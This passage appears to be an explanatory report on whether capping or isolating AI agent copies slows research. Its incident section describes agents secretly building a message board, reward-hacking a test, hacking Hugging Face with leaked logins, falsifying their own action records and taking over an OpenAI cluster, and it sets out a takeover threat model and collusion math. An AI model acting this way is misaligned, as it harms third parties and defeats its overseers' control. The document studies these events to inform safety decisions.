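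Their explanation is statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts has an expected score of μ + σa, where a is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for 100. On the machine-learning task, isolated agents had a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from picking the best of several. In the experiment, the ten teams beat the 100 isolated agents by 17%, somewhat more than the 13% this calculation gives. With teams, as with isolated copies, the developer needs a reliable way to pick the best result.

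Wang and colleagues also found that adding a manager to assign the work made teams worse. Kim and colleagues found that a manager made teams better at financial analysis, where it can hand out the parts of a question at the start. But agents looking for a better algorithm don't know in advance which directions will work.

### Sending corrections instead of everything

*ExComm* (2026) tests a much narrower kind of exchange. Four agents work on the same problem without seeing one another's notes. After each step, a separate checker reads all the notes and looks for factual claims that contradict one another. It uses tools such as web search to check which is right, then sends the answer only to the agents involved. They add it to their notes but keep their original claim, in case the checker is wrong. Another component compares the agents' plans and redirects any that have become too similar.

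With the model Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, *ExComm* averaged 46.2% on contest mathematics and general assistant tasks, compared with 39.8% for four isolated agents that took a vote. Sharing more information brought much smaller gains. Agents that debated their progress averaged 41.0%, and agents that repeatedly continued from a merged version of everyone's work averaged 42.6%. Merging also made the agents' reasoning almost identical. Their diversity score was 4 out of 100, compared with 53 for the debaters and 61 for *ExComm*.

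Corrections and variety helped on different tasks. On mathematics problems from 2024, corrections raised accuracy from 65.3% to 71.4%, and redirecting similar plans added only one more percentage point. On the hardest assistant tasks, corrections made almost no difference (9.0% to 9.3%), while redirecting similar plans raised the score to 14.8%. These tasks can be approached in many ways, so four agents waste most of their effort if they all take the same approach.

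### What isolation would cost

The table shows how much a group's score changed when its agents could exchange information, compared with a similar group of isolated agents.

| Kind of work | Groups compared | Change with exchange | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a computer-checkable proof | Ten teams of ten; 100 isolated agents | +188% | Wang and colleagues |
| Professional work | Eight specialists and a chief executive; eight isolated agents | +47% | Zarov and colleagues |
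| Speeding up chip code (KDA) | Ten teams of ten; 100 isolated agents | +40% | Wang and colleagues |
| Attacking a web browser | Ten teams of ten; 100 isolated agents | +17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Contest mathematics and assistant tasks | Four agents with a checker; four isolated agents | +16% | *ExComm* |
| Speeding up chip code (Kimi-Linear) | Ten teams of ten; 100 isolated agents | −8% | Wang and colleagues |
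| Searching for facts | Eight specialists and a chief executive; eight isolated agents | −22% | Zarov and colleagues |

Isolation hurts performance most when a job is too much for one agent and agents could build on each other's partial progress. On the proof task, a single agent averaged 3.5 out of 100, and the best of 100 isolated agents reached only 19, while the best of ten teams reached 55. Isolation does little harm, or even helps, when one lucky attempt is enough. Its effect is hard to predict, since the two tasks on chip code look alike but gave opposite results.

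Isolation would have cut the best proof score by about two thirds but the best browser attack by only about a seventh. These results come from one task of each kind and one small model, so they are weak evidence that isolation hurts research more than it hurts attacks, but they are a reason to measure both.

### When independence is worth more

Replication is the clearest case for keeping copies apart. Suppose a copy gets a result wrong 10% of the time. If a second copy repeats the work in isolation, and its errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If the second copy reads the first one's answer, and half the time accepts a wrong answer without checking it, both will be wrong 5.5% of the time, so the second copy's agreement is much weaker evidence.

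Copies of one model share some errors, but perhaps fewer than one would expect. *ExComm* sorted the mistakes of four parallel agents by what the other agents believed at the same step. In mathematics, 71.5% of mistakes contradicted another agent's belief, and another agent shared only 5.6%. On assistant tasks, the figures were 67.0% and 13.6%. In the remaining cases, the other agents had no view on the matter. Comparing isolated copies would therefore expose most of these mistakes, but this no longer works once the agents have adopted one another's beliefs, because they stop disagreeing.

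Even short messages can have this effect. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) built teams in which each agent passed on only a summary of its work. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy on command-line tasks rose from 29.6% with one agent to 34.8% with five, then fell to 31.5% with seven, largely because the bigger team ran out of time. The teams were no more reliable from one run to the next than a single agent, even though they included testers and approvers. Sander and colleagues think this is probably because later agents accept earlier agents' framing of the problem. They suggest instructing reviewers to challenge the work.

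Independence also matters when a developer wants many different ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 20 topics and write research proposals, then estimated how many distinct ideas the proposals contained. Groups playing junior researchers produced the equivalent of 8.1 distinct ideas, compared with 4.7 for groups playing experts from different fields. The experts' proposals were rated slightly better, at 8.5 out of ten against 7.9. Denser communication made groups settle on an idea sooner.

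As groups grew from three agents to seven, the total number of distinct ideas per group rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3, so the number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. A developer who wants more ideas would probably do better to run several small groups that can't see one another's work.

Communication doesn't stop a group from running out of ideas either. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents that communicated were 13% ahead of four isolated agents on one task and slightly behind on another, and both groups slowed down over time. When each communicating agent made 30 more proposals, the group's result improved by only 1.4%. On the first task, agents that periodically dropped their old sessions finished 15% ahead of the isolated ones.

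A developer can change how copies communicate during a project. Choi and Jung's agents each wrote a proposal alone before discussion began. *Ask on Demand* (2026) describes a design in which agents explore separately and request specific evidence from another agent's records only when they need it. The order matters because a developer can show isolated copies one another's results at any time, but once the copies have read those results, the developer needs fresh copies to get an independent answer.

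## How many copies does alignment research need?

A developer loses little by capping copies if extra copies would have added little to the research. The power law accounts for duplicated work and time spent coordinating. But some research steps must happen in order, such as waiting for one experiment's results before designing the next, and this separately limits how much extra copies can add.

### Amdahl's law

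The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967 for programs that run on several processors. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a blog post, applies it to AI agents. Let p be the share of a project that copies can do in parallel (here a share of the work, not a chance of success). If the rest has to happen in order, n copies finish the project faster than one copy by a factor of

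1/((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, and copies can divide 90 days of that work among themselves. Ten copies need 10 + 9 = 19 days, so they are 5.3 times as fast. A hundred copies need 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times as fast. No number of copies can finish in less than ten days, so the speed-up never exceeds 10.

| Share of work that can run in parallel | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
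|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Cutting 1,000 copies to 100 would slow the project by only 7% if 90% of the work can run in parallel, but by 45% if 99% can. A developer therefore has to know how much of its research must be done in sequence to estimate how much a cap would slow it.

Amdahl's law overstates what large groups can do because it leaves out duplicated work and coordination. It also treats the share of work that must be done in sequence as fixed. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a variable to models of self-improving AI for how quickly new technology raises the limit on parallel work. For example, a quick test that predicted the result of a long experiment would raise that limit.

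### Five agents on each problem

Anthropic has tested automated alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

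Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) and received a score from a separate evaluator. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. It combined several tests so that a method had to improve results on all of them. The agents posted their results and code on a shared forum with a leaderboard.

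For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150.

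Five agents were enough to produce useful alignment research, and the model cost about $4 an hour per agent. Chen and colleagues used teams of eight and twelve in other experiments, but on different tasks, so the results don't show what the extra agents added.

On sycophancy, agents that could share results on a forum closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for agents without the forum. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these 6.2 percentage points.

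The agents also tended to settle on one approach. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In a test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each member of a team a different human idea to start from. At first these teams explored the equivalent of 3.7 equally common approaches, while teams that shared one starting idea explored 2.8. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and later in the runs both kinds of team explored the equivalent of about 1.3 approaches. Starting from different ideas did not improve the results over seven runs. Adding copies to such a team would probably produce more variations on the method it already used most.

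Trying more methods didn't make up for a narrow test. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored a total of 453 methods to try to improve a single jailbreak score. Each team raised its score, but on average the winning methods made almost no difference on three related tests.

### Experiments, processors and people

Each training run in Anthropic's study took half an hour, but Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when a model works for days. If each test takes three days, ten successive improvements take a month, no matter how many copies the developer runs.

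A developer can run out of computing power before its agents run out of ideas. In an experiment on larger models, Chen and colleagues gave each of 12 agents eight GPUs for a week. A thousand agents with the same equipment would need 8,000 GPUs, and if the developer had only 96, most of the agents would wait in a queue.

Naam cites OpenAI figures that suggest a bottleneck of this kind. Per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The number of experiments is a crude measure, since the experiments may have become larger or better.

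People can also hold up the work. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of research, each building on the last. In each round, agents run 100 half-hour experiments, and then people take two hours to decide what to try next. One copy would need 520 hours, ten copies 70 and 100 copies 25. Adding more copies wouldn't reduce the total further, because the extra ones would have nothing to do, but halving the time people take to decide would cut it to 15 hours.

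A developer could instead use 1,000 copies to try 1,000 methods in each round. If the methods' quality follows a normal distribution, the best one would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, up from about 2.5. But part of the apparent gain would be luck, because a larger search also turns up more methods whose scores are inflated by measurement error. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by Anthropic's agents, and in 26 of those an agent had exploited this error by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score. The more copies a developer runs, the more times it needs to repeat its measurements before trusting the top-scoring method.

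### Can copies choose what to study?

Agents could take over some of the human decisions if they were good at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

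Even on these relatively clear cases, Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the preferred answer only 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though both rank among the best on general tests of agents.

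If 101 copies each had a 60% chance of choosing the better proposal and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. Copies of one model are unlikely to be that independent. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which leaves only about four right out of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on such pairs, models put too much weight on how well each proposal answers the question. A vote among copies with this bias would choose the wrong proposal more consistently than a single copy would.

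### What 936 agents produced

In a much larger experiment, agents were good at checking results but weaker at interpreting them or finding new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the experiment, which comes from a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly on small open language models. People supplied the topics, budgets and hardware but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. The agents set up 229 chat rooms and exchanged around 9,500 messages in them, only about ten per agent, so the group was loosely connected.

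The agents often found their own mistakes. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 withdrew or fixed claims of their own in public before their papers came out, and they did so 32 times between them. Reviewing was cheap. One laboratory founded a journal whose agents wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

The reviews were much more useful when agents ran code. Reviewers that only read the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. In 77 of 156 cases, a criticism that reviewers had called major overturned the study's main conclusion.

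Interpretation was less reliable. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. In alignment research, the same mistake could lead to the conclusion that a model does not deceive because one test found no deception.

Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (learning new things without forgetting old ones) with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, test or problem, compared with 90% of the human papers. Conferences select for novelty, which exaggerates the gap. When AI judges compared the agents' work with ordinary human preprints, they rated it only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale, and about two points higher for rigour.

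The higher overall ratings came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the 34 laboratories that joined later were no better than the human preprints. The agents' chains of citations were no deeper than chance would produce, so there is little sign that hundreds of agents were building on one another's work. In separate trials, showing agents one another's scores made them converge on an early leader, as Anthropic's agents converged on their favourite methods.

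### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The strongest case for very large groups comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question open for roughly 90 years. Zarov and colleagues put the group that made the final proof at around 10,000 agents running at once. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, quotes OpenAI's figures of 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for the work.

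If those 10,000 agents did all the work, each sent about three messages an hour and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. They spent most of their effort on their own reasoning.

One agent writing at the same speed would need about 100 years to produce as much text. It might not need to write as much, because a single agent duplicates less work. If Ord's range for λ held for a group this large, one agent could do the equivalent work in one to six years, and 100 agents could do it in five weeks to three months. A cap of 100 agents would then have delayed the proof by a few weeks or months. This is a rough guess, because the evidence for λ comes from far smaller groups and some problems may be beyond a small group however long it works.

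A small human team provides a partial comparison. Willison reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on closely related problems for almost a year, with extensive help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, before a breakthrough in August 2026. OpenAI's agents needed less than four days, but they ran on a stronger, unreleased model. OpenAI had also started after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved, and it could not rule out that data derived from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. Because of these differences, the comparison cannot show how much of the speed came from the number of agents.

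The proof is still a problem for Naam's sceptical argument. He doubts that even millions or billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents become much better at dividing them up. Here a large group made a breakthrough on one of the hardest problems in mathematics. Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence may still hold, because the ability could have come from the stronger model and the speed from running 10,000 copies. But a developer with a deadline may value a result in four days far more than the same result in a year.

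OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verified it in another 17 hours. OpenAI could therefore let thousands of agents follow doubtful ideas and still know whether the final answer was right. Alignment research rarely has an equally good way to check its results.

### Which alignment tasks suit many copies

| Task | Can copies work in parallel? | How can the developer check the result? | Suits many copies? |
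|---|---|---|---|
| Finding prompts that make a model misbehave | Yes, each attempt is separate | Run the prompt | Yes |
| Rerunning experiments and checking code | Yes | Compare the output with the claim | Yes |
| Fixing a known fault | Partly, since later methods build on earlier ones | Use tests the agents haven't seen | Yes, in small teams |
| Proving a mathematical result | Partly | Use a proof checker | Yes |
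| Studying faults that take days to appear | Yes, but each run takes days | Repeat the long runs | Only if computing power is plentiful |
| Choosing which problems to study | Yes, but copies share biases | Ask experts, who often disagree | No |
| Deciding whether a new model is safe | Partly | No complete test exists | No |

Being able to check results matters at least as much as being able to divide the work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes between failing to find a solution, which the developer would notice, and accepting a convincing solution that is wrong. Running more copies makes the first failure less likely, but not necessarily the second.

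Suppose each copy proposes one solution, one in 100 solutions is right, and reviewers accept every right solution and 5% of the wrong ones. With 100 copies, they would accept about one right solution and five wrong ones. With 10,000 copies, they would accept about 100 right and 495 wrong. The developer is then almost certain to have at least one right solution, but about five in six accepted solutions are still wrong. If reviewers accepted only 0.1% of the wrong solutions, about 91% of the accepted ones would be right, whether the developer ran 100 copies or 10,000.

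A tight cap would hinder alignment research most in searches for rare failures, where each extra copy adds another attempt and the developer can verify a success immediately. These searches are also the alignment work that most resembles an attack. A group of copies that finds thousands of ways around a model's safety training, or thousands of flaws in the software that contains it, has the knowledge it would need to exploit them.

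## What happened when isolated copies found a way to talk?

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided whether agents could communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to do either.

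The two main accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI summarised its own investigation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and gave the details in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

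### The first board

OpenAI's agents work in sandboxes, which are virtual computers that limit what their code can reach. In most training and testing, OpenAI intends each agent to work alone. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared server that stores software packages. The agents began using that server to post messages to one another.

The first message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking other agents to upload a file it needed but could not reach. The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the notes.

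OpenAI missed several warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using the server as a message board during a test. The staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running by 6 July, and the rebuild erased the board. The leaders of the response did not yet know the board existed or understand why it mattered.

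### From a request for help to an attack

Testing resumed on 7 July. The main test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it let some agents run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

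On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. Late that evening one agent, which had concluded that its task was impossible, posted a request for help that started the main board. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each. That is modest compared with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group, whose agents had permission to communicate and sent about 270 messages each in 88 hours. If the "tens of thousands" of agents that OpenAI launched numbered at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them ever joined the board.

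Within hours the group had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. But some agents had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. From then on, the group worked mostly on finding a way to deceive this scorer. Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

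On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details that other people had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private data. A second agent repeated the method and published it, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. That afternoon another agent began running its own commands on the company's servers. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them took part, though some may have done so only briefly. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

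At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator control of one of its research clusters.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July, when a security alert led it to investigate. On 20 July it found evidence that its agents were responsible for the break-in, and it said so publicly the next day.

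### The four causes OpenAI names

The first is reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, including cheating that nobody catches. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that this kind of cheating had become more common as training went on.

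OpenAI also blames the incident on agents persisting with tasks that may be impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

The third cause is unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official messaging tool, which it enables only for some tasks. During training, agents without the tool occasionally found other ways to communicate, and OpenAI believes this behaviour generalised from the team training. In the run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

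This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI describes no experiment that tests it. A developer could test it by training a similar model without any teamwork and checking whether its copies still started message boards. The research model could also have learned the habit directly from the first board, which existed while the model was in training. Training copies to cooperate makes them more useful in a team, as it did for Avalon-M1-Mini, but if OpenAI is right, it may also make them harder to keep apart.

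The last cause is that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote that it should not harm an outside company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

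| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

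The two reports differ slightly about the main motive. OpenAI's summary puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. In the investigators' analysis, about 60 of the 100 agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. In both accounts, most of the agents had a reason connected to their own task. Only about a fifth mentioned helping others, so loyalty to the group does not seem to be why most of them took part.

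### What the group could do that one agent could not

An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer handles that answer. A group can get around this by having one member submit as an experiment for the rest. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered, and one of these experiments revealed part of the command that started the scoring. Other volunteers tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If that failed, the volunteer had almost no chance of completing its own task.

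Some agents pressured others to volunteer. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote that its own prospects were probably close to nothing and that the sacrifice was rational. Many volunteers reasoned similarly because they had already seen the answer by an illegitimate route and expected the scorer to disqualify them. This makes their willingness to risk failure less surprising, though some agents also wrote that they were helping others at no benefit to themselves.

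The group's work could also outlast any one agent. The board's founder gave a file of findings and unfinished projects to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the new agent.

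Some agents looked for login details, some studied the scorer, and others tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully tested this falsification on a small scale. The investigators found no larger cases but could not rule them out.

The agents also improved the board. When the main list of messages became too long, at least two agents independently thought of personal mailboxes, and the practice spread. By 13 July, 19 agents could sign messages so that others could check who had sent them. Agents often understood messages that seem too short to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

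The investigators think that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones alone. The case is strongest for the experiments with submissions, which a lone agent cannot do at all. For the other milestones, this is the investigators' judgement, and they could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the week they studied.

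### What went wrong inside the group

The agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only whether the answer was correct, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer the group had worked out on the first night. Hundreds of agents acted on the same false assumption, and neither their number nor their messages corrected it. Many may have made the assumption because they shared the same weights, and newcomers also picked it up from the board, where the founder told its successor that the scorer was strict.

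The agents also wasted a lot of effort, and the main coordinator complained that too many of them were doing the same work. They overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted.

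Some agents refused to take part. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes others that saw the board and did not join in. Objections could also be selective. One agent vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, because it would mean manipulating a real person, but the same agent had found the Hugging Face login details and the first way into the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but that ethical concerns rarely changed what they did.

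A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered warning a human, and none that tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that there was no user to tell, and none looked for another way to report. A simple reporting channel might have helped in those few cases, but most agents never raised the possibility of reporting.

### How complete is the evidence?

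The investigators estimate that they saw a little over 90% of the activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July. But they worked at OpenAI for only six days, on seven agreed questions. Their remit did not cover the months in which the habit developed, the later break-in at OpenAI, or how training had produced the behaviour.

They also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no case of it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

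Critics objected to these terms, arguing that the scope was too narrow and that an investigation could not be called independent if OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text. They also say they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents.

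These limits matter less for the basic facts, because Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the break-in separately and found the same stolen login details. Findings that depend most on AI classification, such as the agents' motives and the extent of their deception, are less certain.

### A step towards takeover or a freak event?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has a much more alarming personal interpretation. The reward hacking publicly known six months earlier involved single agents editing tests or finding answer files. She feels that the incident was more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover. The takeover she has in mind begins inside an AI company, where agents keep copies running without the company's knowledge and gradually gain control over its newer models. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months of the report.

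Cotra's comparison highlights how much changed in a short time, including the number of agents, the length of their projects and how readily they deceived. But "halfway" is an impression that nobody has a way to measure. As she acknowledges, these agents were not trying very hard to stay hidden. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they reasoned about how to keep people from detecting them.

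OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but also an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. The attack's scale does look exceptional, but its ingredients were not so rare. Agents had started the first board in May during ordinary training, over a missing file. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar boards among other companies' agents, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests.

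Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, took a milder view. He told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had explored its options fairly cautiously. The same article suggested that the models might not have regarded what they did as cheating. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported strong evidence against that suggestion, because agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was not an intended part of the task. Carreira's point about intent is better supported, since the agents were trying to pass a test and at least one avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers because of the harm it might do.

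The milder view is not very reassuring for anyone deciding how many copies to run. On this view, having similar problems and a place to discuss them was enough for a large group of copies to cooperate against their operators' wishes, without any shared plan to seize power.

### Would fewer copies have prevented it?

Nobody has run the same test with fewer agents or without a board. OpenAI shut down the research model after the incident, so the investigators could not run it themselves. They also chose transcripts by searching for signs of the board or the attack, so they could not compare the agents that communicated with the thousands that stayed isolated, some of which may have tried to break out alone.

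Two accidents during the incident come closest to a comparison. First, a server rebuild removed the board. Agents were communicating again within a day of the restart, so erasing their messages achieved very little while the server still let them write new ones. Second, many agents were suddenly lost on 12 July. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards, but the attack had also produced nothing useful about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. Agents still broke into OpenAI's research cluster a week later.

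The order of events suggests that a moderate cap would not have stopped the first steps. Within an hour of the first message, when at most a few dozen agents were on the board, an agent proposed the method for producing any answer. A single agent found both the login details and the first way into Hugging Face. But other agents were searching too, and with fewer of them, the chance that any would find a way in would have been lower. A cap would more clearly have limited the next stage, when hundreds of agents used the same discovery at once.

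A limit on running time might have mattered as much. The founder first asked for help about seven hours after discovering that it could write to the server. If OpenAI had stopped every agent after an hour, the founder would never have posted that message, although a faster agent might have.

Changing the agents' instructions and software may have a larger effect than limiting the number of copies or their communication. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. OpenAI has since also tightened its isolation and extended its monitoring, so repeating the test today would not show which change caused any difference in the results.

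The incident is much better evidence about isolating copies than about limiting how many run at once. OpenAI already had a rule that these agents should not communicate at all. The rule failed because the agents shared a server that nobody had treated as a communication channel.

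## Does the risk of collusion grow with the number of copies?

Economists have studied a similar question about cartels, groups of firms that avoid competing so they can all charge more. They usually conclude that collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows. If copies of an AI model behaved like rival firms, running more of them would reduce the risk. But hundreds of copies joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which is a reason to check how far the comparison holds.

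### Why large cartels tend to fall apart

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and can earn a total profit of π per month if they all keep the price high. Each firm then earns π/n. A firm that cuts its price slightly can take the whole market and earn almost π, but only for one month, because the others respond by cutting their prices to cost and no firm makes a profit after that.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much a firm values the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which lies between 0 and 1. A firm with a δ of 0.9 values a dollar of next month's profit at 90 cents today. Colluding forever is worth

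π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

and cheating is worth π. Colluding is therefore at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and 100 need 0.99. Each extra firm shrinks every member's share of the profit without reducing what that member could gain by cheating.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version of this condition. Collusion lasts if δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P), where a firm earns C per month by colluding, D in the month when it cheats and P per month afterwards. The example above has D = nC and P = 0. The paper also shows that firms have to value the future more if cheating can go unnoticed. In the two-firm example, a 50% chance that cheating goes unnoticed raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to 0.67.

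### Experiments with pricing agents

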